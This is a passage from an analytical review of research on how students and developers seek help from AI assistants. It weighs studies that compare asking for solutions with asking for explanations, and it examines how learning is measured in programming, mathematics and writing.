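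Being able to copy and paste added about three requests for solutions per person (3.07) and almost no requests for explanations (0.03), after adjustment for differences between the participants. Lehmann and colleagues conclude that students prefer solutions. Another possible reason is that copying saves more typing when the message is a whole exercise than when it is a short question about str(). In either case, a minor convenience had a large effect on what people asked for, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that wanting answers is a fixed trait.

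This change also comes close to an experiment on asking for answers. People with copy and paste completed 1.7 more exercises, but they answered 1.4 fewer test questions correctly than people without it who had completed the same number. Each extra exercise was associated with about 0.67 more correct test answers, so the 1.7 extra exercises corresponded to about 1.2 more. That left a net loss of about a quarter of a question, which could easily be chance. People were not randomly assigned to have copy and paste, because the two experiments took place three weeks apart. But the researchers drew participants for both from the same pool, and the groups without the assistant performed about equally well in both.

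### Ten requests for solutions

The researchers also related the test scores of the 94 people who had the assistant to what each of them had asked for. Their regression controls for the first test, prior coding experience, school grades and several other things. Leaving those out, the part about help and practice is:

final test score = … − 0.312 × (requests for solutions) + 0.249 × (requests for explanations) + 0.735 × (exercises completed)

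Suppose Ana and Ben are alike in everything else the model includes, and both complete 14 exercises. Ana asks for no solutions and Ben asks for ten. The model predicts that Ben will answer 10 × 0.312 = 3.12 fewer questions correctly on the final test than Ana. Each extra exercise is associated with 0.735 more correct answers, so Ben would need 3.12 ÷ 0.735 ≈ 4.2 extra exercises, or about 18 in total, to match Ana's predicted score. If the ten solutions saved him enough time for five more exercises, his predicted score would be slightly higher than hers.

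Explanations involve a similar trade-off. Among people who completed the same number of exercises, ten more requests for explanations were associated with 2.49 more correct answers. But someone who spent so long reading the explanations that she completed four fewer exercises would score lower overall. When the model did not adjust for completed exercises, requests for explanations had almost no association with the final score (−0.003 each). Requests for solutions were still associated with lower scores (−0.195 each), but this association was not statistically significant at the usual level.

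None of this shows that Ben would have scored higher if he had asked for fewer solutions. Suppose Ana did her 14 exercises alone, while Ben got stuck on ten of his and had the assistant do them. Ben would probably score lower than Ana on the test even if the solutions had taught him something, because he already found programming harder. Comparing people who completed the same number of exercises makes this problem worse, because it matches people who did the exercises themselves with people who had the assistant do them.

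The first test is meant to correct for differences in ability, but it cannot show much about how quickly participants would learn, because most were complete beginners and got only about three of the 20 questions right. Those with lower scores did not ask for significantly more solutions, which counts a little against the idea that the weakest participants asked most. On the other hand, the six people in the first experiment who had the assistant but never used it improved by 7.8 questions, compared with 5.4 for the AI group as a whole. As in the fraction experiment, those who chose to do without help seem to have been unusually able or keen.

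The effect of asking for solutions is also hard to separate from the effect of using the assistant heavily. The number of solutions a person requested correlated at 0.81 with the total number of messages they sent. When Lehmann and colleagues added the total to the model, the estimate for each solution request shrank from −0.312 to −0.223 and lost significance (p = 0.09). They treat the overlap as a reason to leave the total out, which is defensible, but a sample of 94 people is too small to show whether wanting solutions mattered or relying on the assistant in general did.

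People with the assistant also thought they had learned more than their test results justified, by about a third of a point on a five-point scale. Learners may therefore not notice if asking for solutions holds them back.

### Students who ask because they are struggling

*Help-Seeking Behaviors in Artificial Intelligence* (Fudge, 2026), a dissertation, classified 1,024 sessions in which 87 novice programmers used a chatbot that their course provided. It called sessions aimed at learning "adaptive" and sessions aimed at completing a task "maladaptive." More maladaptive sessions predicted lower midterm scores and smaller gains in computational literacy, while adaptive sessions were associated with higher midterm scores.

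Total use predicted the scores poorly because the two kinds of session had opposite associations with them, which masked each other. The pattern was similar in Yin, Gan and Zhao's survey.

Fudge also ran a small randomized trial in which 39 students had a chatbot that took the course context into account and 48 did not. The students with the context-aware chatbot did better in the analysis that controlled for how students had used the chatbot. But the kind of chatbot may have changed how students used it, and controlling for something that happens after randomization loses much of the benefit of randomizing.

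As in the questionnaire studies of grades, poor results may have led to the requests rather than the other way round. The clearest evidence on this is in *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (Chen, Judicke and colleagues, 2026), a study of 153 undergraduates learning to write proofs at Carnegie Mellon University. The students had two AI tools. One was a chatbot meant to give hints rather than complete answers, although students could press it for more. The other gave feedback on a proof only after the student submitted an attempt.

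Students were randomly assigned to get both tools after either the first midterm or the second. Early access raised homework scores by 2.56 points. On the second midterm, which everyone took without AI, the early group scored 2.47 points lower after adjustment for first-midterm scores. This difference was not significant, and the plausible range ran from 5.6 points lower to 0.7 points higher. Early access therefore had no detectable benefit on the exam and may have lowered scores.

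Once everyone had access, students who sent the chatbot 100 more messages scored about three points lower on the third midterm. This held after the researchers controlled for students' second midterm scores, their use of the feedback tool, and their confidence earlier in the course. Less confident students also used the chatbot more. Among students with the same score on the second midterm, those one point higher on the seven-point confidence scale sent 39% fewer messages.

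The controls account for students who were already struggling at the second midterm, but not for those who began to struggle later. A student might do well on that exam, get lost when the course moves on to a new topic, send the chatbot dozens of messages, and do badly on the third midterm. Her earlier score and confidence would not have predicted this. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that such unmeasured differences may contribute to the result, but they think the more likely explanation is that students let the chatbot do reasoning they needed to practise.

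Their exam analysis cannot test that explanation directly, because it counts every message alike, whether or not the student was asking for an answer. The researchers did label what students wanted when they opened a session, and found that 51 of the 106 people who used the chatbot had asked for an answer at least once. But they used these labels to describe the conversations, not to predict exam scores.

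In one of their conversations, a student made a good request but got bad help, as in the algebra example. The student wanted to count the five-card hands with exactly two jacks. After choosing the jacks, the student chose three different ranks for the other cards and then a suit for each. The student already knew the accepted answer and wanted to understand why this method gave a different one. The method counts too few hands because it misses those in which two of the other cards share a rank, such as a pair of queens. The chatbot, which ran on a model from August 2024, said the method counted too many.

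*LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that differences in help have much effect on exam scores. Its basic models explained about 12% to 30% of the variation in scores on three exams that students took without AI. Adding how much the assistant had left for the student to do explained only one or two percentage points more. None of the improvements was significant, and for one exam the association went in the opposite direction. However, more than 95% of the assistant's replies either explained or solved the problem, and few merely hinted, so the data are poorly suited to detecting the effects of getting less help.

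### Repeating the tests with newer models

Lehmann and colleagues used GPT-3.5, and today's assistants are far better at programming. This may not matter much for simple exercises, since GPT-3.5 could already solve every question in their experiments. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (Li, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.5. In its main study, adults played out the end of a game of Othello, a board game in which the player with more of the 64 discs wins, and then played two more endings alone. For the first ending, 111 players had the assistant and 100 did not. Li, Bianchi and colleagues also told the assistant the best next move, so that wrong answers would not complicate the results.

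Players who more often asked what to play did better in the first game, which they played with the assistant (a correlation of 0.375), and worse in the games they played alone (−0.222). Players who more often explained what they were thinking did better alone (0.358), but no better with the assistant. One player sent the assistant five messages in 68 seconds, asking where to play and then just "now?" four times. This player narrowly won with 33 discs, but averaged 24 alone. Another never asked for a move, but asked whether edge squares were usually better than middle ones. This player lost the first game badly with 19 discs and complained that the assistant had been unhelpful, but then averaged 36 alone, which tied for the best result in the study. Li and colleagues chose these two as extreme cases, but across all players, those who did better with the assistant also tended to do worse without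 it (−0.307).

People who had the assistant did no worse on average than people who had never had it. They finished the later games with 0.25 more discs, a difference that could easily be chance. The players who most often explained their thinking did significantly better than the no-AI group, by about 1.8 discs. Explaining one's thinking is not quite the same as asking for a hint, though, because messages that counted as thinking aloud, such as "Is a7 good? That's my initial thought", often got a direct answer.

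The players also chose how to talk to the assistant, so the selection problem remains. The researchers controlled for players' self-rated skill, whether their first move was right and how confident they were in it. These measures hardly predicted unaided play even among people who never had the assistant, so controlling for them does little to address selection. Li and colleagues accept that thinking aloud may simply be a sign that a player is paying attention to the board. A trial of developers learning a new programming library has the same problem, because the developers also chose how to use their assistant.

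In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) came closer to randomizing how people ask for help. They gave 704 people in Britain fraction problems like those in Liu and colleagues' experiments, followed by six problems without help. Their assistant, which ran on the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, offered guidance by default and gave the full answer only when explicitly asked. After each practice problem, some participants saw a short message about how much of the work the assistant had done and what that meant for their practice. The message did not tell them how much help to ask for next.

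The messages roughly halved the odds of asking for a full answer on a given problem (odds ratio 0.47) and raised the odds of solving a test problem by about half (odds ratio 1.51). Because the messages were randomly assigned, this is good evidence that they improved learning, but weaker evidence that they did so by reducing requests for answers. Among people with no other intervention, requests for full answers fell from 18% of the nine practice problems to 13%, or less than half a problem per person. The share of test problems solved rose from 62% to 67%, which is a large gain for such a small drop in requests. The messages also encouraged people to notice whether they understood the method, which might help them learn regardless of what they asked for.

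The same experiment only partly repeats the result about access. People who had the assistant without the messages solved 62% of the test problems, against 65% for people who had no AI. This difference is not significant, but the groups were too small to rule out a loss as large as the six points in Liu and colleagues' second experiment. A smaller loss might also be expected here, because Maier and colleagues told participants in advance that they would take the test alone, and only 39% of those who had the assistant without the messages ever asked it for a full answer. In the earlier experiment, 61% mainly asked for full answers.

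Chen and colleagues propose a more direct test that would randomly assign students to three groups. The assistant would give answers to the first group, give only hints to the second, and comment on students' own attempts in the third. All three groups would use the same model and course material. A similar high-school trial has already compared an ordinary chatbot with a restricted tutor.

### Tests weeks or years later

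In the fraction and reading experiments, the test began as soon as the assistant disappeared. Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why people might then give up more easily. One is that after getting answers in seconds, people find ordinary effort slow by comparison. If so, the effect might wear off in an hour. The other is that people who don't struggle with problems never find out what they can do. That effect would presumably last until they practised alone, and so would any failure to learn the skill itself.

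Some evidence suggests lasting effects. Liu and colleagues cite a randomized trial by Barcaui (2025) in which undergraduates did worse over the longer term after AI-assisted coursework. But *Beyond Access* (2026) reports almost identical final exam scores in an undergraduate statistics course for students with unrestricted use of an AI and students with none. The uncertainty was large, so this is only weak evidence that unrestricted use did no harm. Akgun and Toker (2026), in *Do Gains from Generative AI-Enabled Adaptive Pretesting Persist?*, followed undergraduates for seven weeks and concluded that lasting learning depended on how their AI-supported practice was organised. They compared practice schedules but did not separate requests for answers from requests for hints.

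*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of what students know later. It used ten years of records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform, to compare word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with problems that require working with an on-screen graph. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT appeared, the time college students spent on word problems while studying fell by 27% relative to graph problems. High-school students showed a similar drop, but ten-year-olds showed none. College students did not speed up on word problems in supervised placement tests, which suggests that those who sped up elsewhere were using AI.

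The researchers then looked at how well students remembered the material in supervised tests, using questions the platform had assigned at random. The odds of a correct answer on word problems fell by 25% relative to graph problems. If students had previously got 70% right, they would now get about 64% right. The estimate is based on 6,698 answers and is imprecise. The fall in the odds could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 44%.

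Rismanchian and colleagues argue that only AI explains the whole pattern, because the odds of a correct answer on word problems rose by 85% in unsupervised tests. That rise is strong evidence that students use AI when nobody is watching, but the decline in supervised tests could have a separate cause. For example, if students had become worse at reading since the pandemic, they would do worse on word problems than on graphs under supervision, but could still get the answers from a chatbot at home. The records also don't include students' conversations with AI, so the students who spent less time on word problems may have pasted them into a chatbot for the answer, as the researchers suppose, or may have got a quick explanation and moved on.

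## Why asking for the answer does not show what it is for

Transcripts of those students' conversations would show who asked an AI for answers, but not why they wanted them. Nelson-Le Gall defined the two kinds of help-seeking by intention, and researchers usually see only the request. Someone who asks for a finished program may mean to hand it in or to take it apart and see how it works, and someone who wants only corrected code may ask for an explanation because the code tends to come with it.

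Suppose a beginner is writing a Python program that counts how often each word occurs in a text. She uses a dictionary that links each word to its count, and writes `counts[word] += 1` to add one whenever a word comes up. The program stops with an error at the first word because the dictionary has no count to add to yet. She can ask an assistant for a corrected line or for the reason the line fails, and she can use either reply in different ways.

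| | She copies the response | She works through the response |
|---|---|---|
| She asks for the answer | She asks for a corrected line, pastes in `counts[word] = counts.get(word, 0) + 1`, sees that the program runs, and goes on to the next exercise. | She asks for a corrected line and gets the same one. She tries `counts.get("cat", 0)` by itself, sees that it gives 0 for a word the dictionary doesn't contain, and later uses it in another program unaided. |
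| She asks for an explanation | She asks why the line fails. The reply explains the error and ends with the corrected line, so she skips to the end and pastes it in. | She asks why the line fails, reads that a new word has no entry, and writes her own check that gives each new word a count of 1. |

The two students in each row send the same message, so counting requests for solutions and explanations, as in Lehmann and colleagues' experiments, cannot distinguish between them.

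The student who asks for the corrected line and then experiments with it is using it as a worked example, a complete solution studied to learn how to solve similar problems. If she planned this when she asked, her request was instrumental, even though she used the same words as the student who pasted the line and moved on. The student who asked for an explanation but skipped it to get to the code probably learned less than the one who experimented, although asking for an explanation looks more studious.

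How she uses the reply is better evidence of her purpose than the request is, but it can mislead too. She might have wanted only to get the program running and then become curious about `get`, or she might have meant to study the line and run out of time.

### The hint that gives the answer

Researchers who build tutoring software encountered this problem well before chat assistants existed. The Geometry Cognitive Tutor, for example, sets a problem and gives the student boxes to fill in, such as the sizes of the angles in a polygon. A student who is stuck can ask for hints, which start general and become more specific. After the last one, known as the bottom-out hint, the student only has to type the answer. A student who stops at the first hint that lets her continue takes only as much help as she needs, which fits Nelson-Le Gall's definition of instrumental help-seeking.

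LearnLab's *Clicking through hints* describes students who request hints too quickly to read any but the last one. Roll, Aleven and McLaren report in *The Help Tutor* that such rapid requests made up 30% of students' actions in one study. Both sources treat this behaviour as "help abuse". Roll and colleagues suggest that students act on mistaken rules, including the rule that a correct answer means they have achieved the goal. A student who thinks that way is seeking executive help.

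Education Week (2011) went further. It reported Ido Roll's finding that 82% of students who used a hint tool clicked through to the answer without stopping to read, and described them as "aiming to cheat". Some may have been, and the same article mentions a 2008 study in which students often hunted for the answer when they were frustrated or disliked the subject, both of which are reasons to want to get a problem over with. But a student who wanted a worked example would also have clicked through the hints, because that was the easiest way to get one. LearnLab adds that students typically study the last hint for some time before doing what it says. They may spend some of that time finding the answer in the text, but some students may be trying to understand the hint.

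Aleven and Koedinger, two of the researchers behind the geometry tutor, raised this possibility early on. In *Limitations of Student Control* (2000), they asked whether students know when they need help. They also suggested a connection between the last hint and self-explanation, in which students work out for themselves why each step of a solution follows. Much of the later software still had a rule that treated going straight to the last hint as undesirable.

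A program called the Help Tutor commented on students' use of hints while they worked. In *Help Helps, but only so Much*, Aleven, Roll and colleagues report that these comments led students in a classroom study to use hints more deliberately. Students can evidently change how they use hints when software corrects them, but they may still want the same thing from the hints as before.

### How long a student spends on the answer

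Research on worked examples shows that students often learn well from complete solutions, especially if they explain the steps to themselves. Experiments with AI-written letters suggest that people can also learn to write from complete examples. Shih, Koedinger and Scheines (2008), in *A Response Time Model for Bottom-Out Hints as Worked Examples*, looked for signs of students learning from hints that gave the answer, using the records of 39 students who had used the geometry tutor. A student who thinks about the hint will pause before typing the answer or just afterwards, while one who only wants to get past the step can type it and carry on at her normal pace.

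The records contained only the time between one action and the next, so the researchers had to separate thinking about the hint from typing and from work on the next step. For most of the students without any further prompts to explain their answers, the estimate was in effect:

time on the hint = (time from hint to answer − time to type an answer) + (time on the next step − usual time on a step)

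Suppose a student typically enters the answer 9 seconds after seeing the last hint, and her quickest answer overall took 1 second. That leaves 8 seconds of thinking before she types. She typically spends 14 seconds on the next step, but only 10 when she solved the previous step without the last hint. She probably spends the extra 4 seconds looking back at the hint, which makes 12 seconds in all. Shih and colleagues used each student's median times so that an occasional long break would not distort the result, since the longest gap in their records was more than 25 minutes.

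In one group of 18 students, those who spent longer thinking about last hints tended to learn more (a correlation of 0.48 with the gain from pretest to post-test). Total time spent working had a weaker correlation with the gain (0.23). In another group of 19, the software asked students to name the theorem behind each correct answer, and the researchers used the time this took to measure some of the thinking directly. The correlation in that group was 0.41. It is more believable that the pauses had something to do with reasoning because two ways of measuring gave similar results.

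With so few students, the true correlations could be close to zero or much stronger. Students who pause over a hint may also be more conscientious in general. Shih and colleagues found almost no correlation between time spent on the hint and pretest scores, so that time does not seem to be a stand-in for what students already knew. But they also report that many pretest scores were bunched near the bottom (a floor effect), which made the pretest poor at separating stronger students from weaker ones.

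Changes within the same student are somewhat harder to attribute to a lasting trait. For 15 students who had to name theorems, the researchers compared an estimate of time spent on last hints from the first fifth of their work with one from all of it. Students whose time went up tended to learn more (0.38), though this did not reach the usual level of significance. Having to name theorems did not increase time on last hints on average.

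This method can separate students who think about the answer from students who merely enter it, but it was not meant to show why they asked for it. Shih and colleagues assumed that thinking about the hint would help whether a student wanted a worked example or wanted to cheat the software, and they left distinguishing the two aims to later research. They also had only one estimate per student, so they could not classify individual requests.

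Timing would be harder to interpret with an assistant, because its reply might be one line or forty. *Examining Student Effort on Hint through Response Time Decomposition* tries to allow for a similar difficulty on a learning platform where some help is text and some is video, since a student who sits through a long video has not necessarily made more effort than one who reads a sentence. A programmer may also leave a reply on the screen while she does something else.

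### Six patterns among developers learning a library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) got a fuller record of what people did by recording developers' screens as they learned Trio. Trio is a Python library for programs that do several things at once, such as printing a timer every second while other functions run. All 52 developers had used Python for more than a year, and none had used Trio. A randomly chosen half had a GPT-4o assistant that could see their code and write a complete, correct solution when asked. Everyone could read the instructions and search the web. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, then took a quiz without AI on Trio's concepts, reading code and finding errors.

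The developers with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower out of 27 (p = 0.010), which Shen and Tamkin describe as a 17% difference, although it is closer to 15%. The assistant did not make people significantly faster, but everyone who had it finished the second task, while four of the 26 controls ran out of time. The gap in scores was widest on the questions about finding errors. The controls had met more errors during the tasks (a median of three, against one with the assistant), and they had to understand how Trio works to fix some of them. Shen and Tamkin think the controls learned a good deal from fixing these errors. That is plausible, though the controls also wrote more of the code themselves.

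They then sorted the people who had the assistant into six patterns based on what they asked, how often they asked and how long they spent coding.

| Pattern | People | What they did | Quiz score | Minutes on tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation then comprehension | 2 | Had the assistant write code, then asked about it | 86% | 24 |
| Hybrid code and explanation | 3 | Asked for code and an explanation together | 68% | 24 |
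| Conceptual inquiry | 7 | Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 65% | 22 |
| AI delegation | 4 | Had the assistant write all the code | 39% | 19.5 |
| Progressive reliance | 4 | Asked a question or two, then handed over the coding | 35% | 22 |
| Iterative debugging | 4 | Kept asking the assistant to check or fix their code | 24% | 31 |

The two people who scored 86% and the four who scored 39% started in nearly the same way, by getting the assistant to write the code and putting it into their own files. Only the two top scorers then asked the assistant about what it had written. Classifying people by whether they asked for code would have put both groups together, along with the three who asked for code with an explanation. Those three and the two top scorers averaged 75%, compared with 65% for the seven people who asked only about concepts. At least for these five, getting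 the code did not prevent them from learning about the library.

These groups are tiny. If a third person had asked for code and then asked about it, but had scored 39%, the average for that pattern would have dropped from 86% to 70%. The two people who did follow that pattern may simply have been good programmers, and the averages do not adjust for that. Combining the patterns makes the averages less sensitive to one person's score. The twelve people in the top three rows averaged 69%, and the twelve in the bottom three averaged 33%. But Shen and Tamkin used the quiz results to divide the patterns into high-scoring and low-scoring ones, so there was bound to be some gap. Two of the 26 people with the assistant are not in any of the six groups.

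As in the fraction experiments, the researchers randomized only access to the assistant, not how people used it.

The people who kept asking the assistant to debug are the hardest to classify. They had code of their own to check, so they were not asking for a solution before trying anything. Yet they had the lowest scores and took the longest. One message that counted as debugging asked whether the code looked right and, if so, proposed moving on to the next function. Its writer wanted the assistant to do the checking, which is executive help with one part of the task. These people may also have asked for repeated checks because they already could not follow what was happening, in which case the requests may not have caused their low scores.

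No single message would have identified them either. Each of the four sent at least five messages, or at least 20 in total, but Shen and Tamkin labelled only nine messages in the whole study as debugging. More than half of this group's messages must therefore have been something else, such as requests for code or explanations. Requests for explanations also did not distinguish the other patterns. Recordings were available for 25 people who had the assistant, and 21 of them asked for at least one explanation, so at least eight of the twelve people in the low-scoring groups must have done so.

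How people transferred the code into their files did not help to distinguish them. Nine pasted it and nine retyped it, and the two groups had similar quiz scores, although retyping took longer. Someone can retype forty lines without thinking about any of them, even though it may look more like work than pasting. This is one reason Shih and colleagues' method subtracts the time it takes to enter an answer.

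The instructions make it even harder to tell what people wanted. Shen and Tamkin told everyone to finish the tasks as quickly as possible, paid a flat fee of $150, and prompted those who had the assistant to use it. Someone who had the assistant write everything was doing more or less what the researchers had asked. Afterwards, some people with the assistant wrote that they had been "lazy" or wished they had focused more on the details of Trio. They seem to have cared about understanding the library, at least in retrospect, but not enough to slow down during the tasks.

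Both groups worked under the same instructions, so this does not undermine the comparison between them, but it limits what we can learn from the patterns about developers at work. A developer who has to maintain a Trio program for the next year has a reason to ask how the code works, while the people in this experiment had little reason beyond the quiz. Shen and Tamkin acknowledge that their participants had less incentive to learn than they would have in a real job.

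### Passive requests and what students did next

Jin and colleagues developed RelianceScope to assess how students ask for help separately from how they use the response. They applied it to 79 students who were learning Vue.js, a toolkit for building web pages, by making a to-do list with a chatbot's help. They divided the students' messages, code changes and copying records into 427 segments, each about one piece of knowledge, such as how to define a method. For each segment, they classified the student's help-seeking and response use as passive, active or constructive.

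A student who pastes the exercise instructions into the chat is asking passively. Asking a specific question is active, and deciding what form the help should take, such as an example instead of the answer, is constructive. The same levels describe how the student uses the reply. Pasting it into the program is passive, looking critically at part of it is active, and using it to write something of one's own is constructive. When a segment showed signs of more than one level, the researchers chose the least passive.

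Even with this rule, 44% of the segments, or about 188, were passive in both respects. In 46 of them, the student pasted in the instructions and then pasted the reply straight into the code. The others are less clear-cut, because a student who reads a reply without asking anything further or changing the relevant code also counts as passive. That student may have ignored the reply or studied it as closely as some students studied the last hint in the geometry tutor.

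Passive help-seeking also differs from executive help-seeking. Jin and colleagues grade requests by how much the student specifies, so a precise request for the line that adds an item to a list could count as active even if the student only wants to paste it, and a vague plea for help could count as passive even if a hint would satisfy the student. They also give requesting a direct answer as an example of passive response use, because a student may do it when she cannot make sense of the previous reply. This is a reasonable way to describe a conversation, but it does not establish whether a request for an answer is executive or instrumental.

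The help-seeking level was a poor predictor of how students used the replies. It differed from the level of response use in 46% of the segments. Students who asked more actively tended to use the replies more actively, but the association was very weak (0.092, where 1 would be a perfect match). One student repeatedly submitted the exercise instructions, and from these requests alone seemed to want the program written, but then wrote the code independently, using the replies as a guide.

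Some students had the opposite problem and got answers they didn't want. In a survey afterwards, 17 of 91 students said they had trouble working out what to ask or how to ask it. One wanted to ask questions that would help them learn, but could not find wording that kept the chatbot from revealing the code. A student like this may look like an executive help-seeker in the records because she has trouble describing the help she wants.

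Jin and colleagues also compared the patterns with scores on a ten-question test, leaving out ten students who never used the chatbot. Each additional segment that combined passive asking with constructive use was associated with a score about 0.4 points higher, and each additional segment that combined active asking with passive use with a score about 0.6 points lower. These results fit the idea that how students use a reply matters more than how they ask for it. The other patterns complicate that idea. Passive asking with passive use, the most common pattern and the one that looks most like over-reliance, had almost no association with scores. The estimate for constructive asking with passive use was positive but too uncertain to mean much.

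The test was not well suited to finding such differences because students averaged 9 out of 10, which left little room for higher scores. The researchers also estimated separate associations for nine patterns from 69 students, and they acknowledge that they have no strong statistical evidence linking the patterns to learning. With nine comparisons, the higher scores for passive asking with constructive use could easily be due to chance, though the lower scores for active asking with passive use are less likely to be.

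The association may also be weak because many students did not need the help. Most segments (81%) dealt with knowledge the exercise was meant to teach, and in 46% of those the student had already answered the pretest question about it correctly. A student who can already write an event handler loses little by pasting one in. However, students used the chatbot in much the same way whether or not they had answered correctly, and a student who can answer a multiple-choice question may still be unable to write the code.

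The chatbot probably also affected the results. Jin and colleagues told it not to give all the answer code at once, because it might otherwise have given a complete answer to students who asked for a hint. A student who pasted in the instructions may therefore have received only part of the solution and had to write the rest. With an assistant that supplied all the code, the same request might have led to copying. The researchers had also divided the exercise into six steps, and none of the 79 students asked for the whole program at once.

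The study excluded 11 other records because the students had pasted in code from elsewhere, presumably a general-purpose chatbot. If those students went there for complete solutions, the study left out some of the people most likely to be seeking executive help.

### Evidence of what someone wanted

To work out what a person wanted, a researcher needs to see that person do something that makes sense for one aim and not for the other. Pasting an error message into a chat doesn't show which aim she had, since she would do it whether she wanted to fix the program or understand the error. Asking how the code works after it runs is much more informative, because it takes time and brings her no closer to finishing. The two top scorers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment did this even though they had been told to hurry, so they seem to have wanted to learn. Silence is harder to interpret, because a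 person who asks nothing more may have lost interest or may be reading.

A person's attempts before asking for help, like the tentative answers that Nelson-Le Gall collected, are better evidence of whether they needed help than of why they wanted it. An assistant's records could show these attempts if they included the user's own code. But the developers who kept asking for debugging had made attempts too. Asking before trying does not prove executive help-seeking either. A developer who has never seen Trio might sensibly start by studying a complete program, as a student might with a worked example in a textbook.

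Edits are most revealing when the assistant's code would have worked unchanged. Any user has to change a file name if the program won't run otherwise, but a beginner who deletes a working line and writes her own version is probably practising, unless she is trying to hide from a teacher that she copied it. These judgements are hard to make consistently. In the final round of classification, Jin and colleagues agreed on 83.6% of their labels for help-seeking but only 71.6% for response use. The language models they tested also tended to classify requests better than response use.

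With current coding agents, researchers will often have less user behavior to observe, because the agents can edit a program directly and the user doesn't need to paste anything. A researcher would then have to look at whether the user opens the changed files, tests them or asks about them.

The only direct evidence of people's goals is what they say they want, which may not match what they ask for, as with the adolescents in *Regulating the AI Tutor*. Some of them may have given the answer that sounded best, while others may have been unable to turn a goal into a suitable question, like some students in Jin and colleagues' survey. A goal stated at the start may also no longer apply later. The four developers in the progressive-reliance group began by asking questions and ended by handing over the coding, so a researcher would have to ask about goals again when the requests changed. But asking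 frequently might change what people ask for, as the messages did in Maier and colleagues' experiment.

A researcher could avoid some of these difficulties by giving people working code as soon as they asked for it, then offering an explanation they could open or ignore without affecting their pay or the task. Someone who had said she wanted to learn, then opened the explanation and tried changing the code, very probably wanted the answer as a worked example. Someone who ignored the explanation might have wanted only the code, or might already have understood how it worked. A short question about how the code worked would help to show which.

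## How the distinction applies to writing

Over-reliance on AI is harder to measure in essays than in programming, where a researcher can check whether the code runs and ask a short question to see whether someone understands it. Two students can argue opposite sides of an essay question and both do well, so there is no single correct answer for them to copy. Hossain and Nawmi (2026), in *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing*, conclude that academic writing has "no correctness signal" by which to judge whether someone relied on AI too much. This is true of the argument and the prose, but not of the citations, because an assistant can invent a source.

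Writing also involves several kinds of work: finding ideas, planning, drafting and revising. In 1981 Linda Flower and John Hayes described writers as moving back and forth between such activities instead of finishing them one at a time. Someone drafting a paragraph may notice that her argument fails and look for a better one. Carl Bereiter and Marlene Scardamalia later distinguished "knowledge telling", in which writers set down what they already think, from "knowledge transforming", in which they work out what they think by writing. *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (Hossain, 2026) uses both theories to argue that a student loses little by having AI tidy her sentences but a good deal by having it produce her argument.

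A student can seek executive help with one part of an essay and do the rest herself. For example, an AI assistant may plan the essay while she does all of the drafting.

### One essay, six requests

Suppose a student has to write 800 words on whether schools should start later. Which parts she should do herself depends on what the assignment is meant to teach. It might teach her to build an argument from evidence, or it might be for a class of people learning to write English. In the table, "delegation" means she hands over a part the assignment isn't trying to teach. As with code, she might ask for any of the help listed there to study the reply, but the table assumes she isn't doing that.

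| Request | If the assignment teaches argument | If it teaches written English |
|---|---|---|
| "Write it." | Executive | Executive |
| "Give me three reasons for a later start." | Executive | Delegation |
| "Put my notes in a sensible order." | Mostly executive, since the order is part of the argument | Delegation |
| "Turn my outline into paragraphs." | Executive for the links between her points | Executive |
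| "Correct my grammar." | Delegation | Executive |
| "What is weak in my second paragraph?" | Instrumental | Instrumental, if she wants to know about her sentences |

In the argument class, a student who has an assistant turn her outline into paragraphs may never notice a gap in her reasoning, even though the reasons in the outline are her own. Suppose the outline says "pupils are tired" and then "start later". The draft has to explain why a later start would mean more sleep. If she writes it herself, she may discover that she has no explanation, whereas an assistant will supply one for her.

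The last request comes closest to Nelson-Le Gall's idea of instrumental help. Suppose the second paragraph cites a survey in which most pupils say they are tired, and concludes that a later start would help. The assistant replies that the pupils might then go to bed later. She now has to find better evidence or make a weaker claim herself.

But finding the weakness is also part of revising. If the course is teaching students to review their own drafts, she has asked the assistant to do the reviewing, and her request is executive for finding the weakness and instrumental for fixing it. She would have done more of the work herself if she had asked whether the survey supports her conclusion, because she would have already found the doubtful step. Most assignments have several aims and many don't state them, so a student may not know which parts she can safely hand over.

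### Four types of reliance

Hossain and Nawmi built the Generative AI Reliance Types Scale, a questionnaire about reliance on AI in academic writing in which students rate 20 statements from 1 to 7. They tested it on 382 undergraduates at a public university in the United States. In another paper, Hossain used the same students to study who relies on AI in which way. Both papers divide reliance into four types and assign each student to the type on which they scored highest.

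| Type | What the statements describe | Nearest kind of help-seeking | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic | Setting objectives before using AI, checking its facts, revising its text heavily | Neither, since most of it is response use | 131 |
| Instrumental | Having AI make an outline, rephrase sentences or summarise sources | Executive for the part handed over | 118 |
| Dialogic | Brainstorming, asking follow-up questions, writing text jointly over several rounds | Either | 116 |
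| Dependent | Accepting AI text by default, revising it little, feeling uneasy about starting without AI | Executive | 17 |

"Instrumental" again means something different from what Nelson-Le Gall meant, because a student who has AI make her outline has not asked for just enough help to make it herself. Hossain describes outlining as a mechanical task, but in the argument class, outlining would be much of what the student was there to learn.

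Strategic reliance does not correspond to instrumental help-seeking either. One of its statements is about planning which sections to draft with AI. A student who planned to have AI draft every section and then checked all the facts could score high on strategic reliance while seeking executive help throughout.

The dependent type is closest to executive help-seeking, but its four statements mix different kinds of over-reliance. They include accepting text one could have written oneself, which is taking unneeded help, and feeling uneasy about starting without AI, which questionnaires on AI dependence measure. They also include rarely questioning the accuracy of AI suggestions, which makes it easier to accept wrong output.

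The students' answers fitted five groups better than the four types. A four-factor model scored 0.795 on a fit index where researchers usually want at least 0.90. The score rose to 0.916 when Hossain and Nawmi split strategic reliance into planning one's use of AI and evaluating its output. Students agreed much more that they evaluated the output (an average of 5.11) than that they planned their use (3.54).

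It is less clear that instrumental and dialogic reliance are separate. Scores on the two correlated at 0.77, and an exploratory analysis by Hossain put all eight statements into one factor. But Hossain and Nawmi found that merging the two types of reliance made the model's fit considerably worse. Both analyses used the same students' answers, so researchers will have to repeat the test on other students to settle the question. The statements seemed to work the same way for men and women, for science and other students, and for students whose parents had and hadn't been to college.

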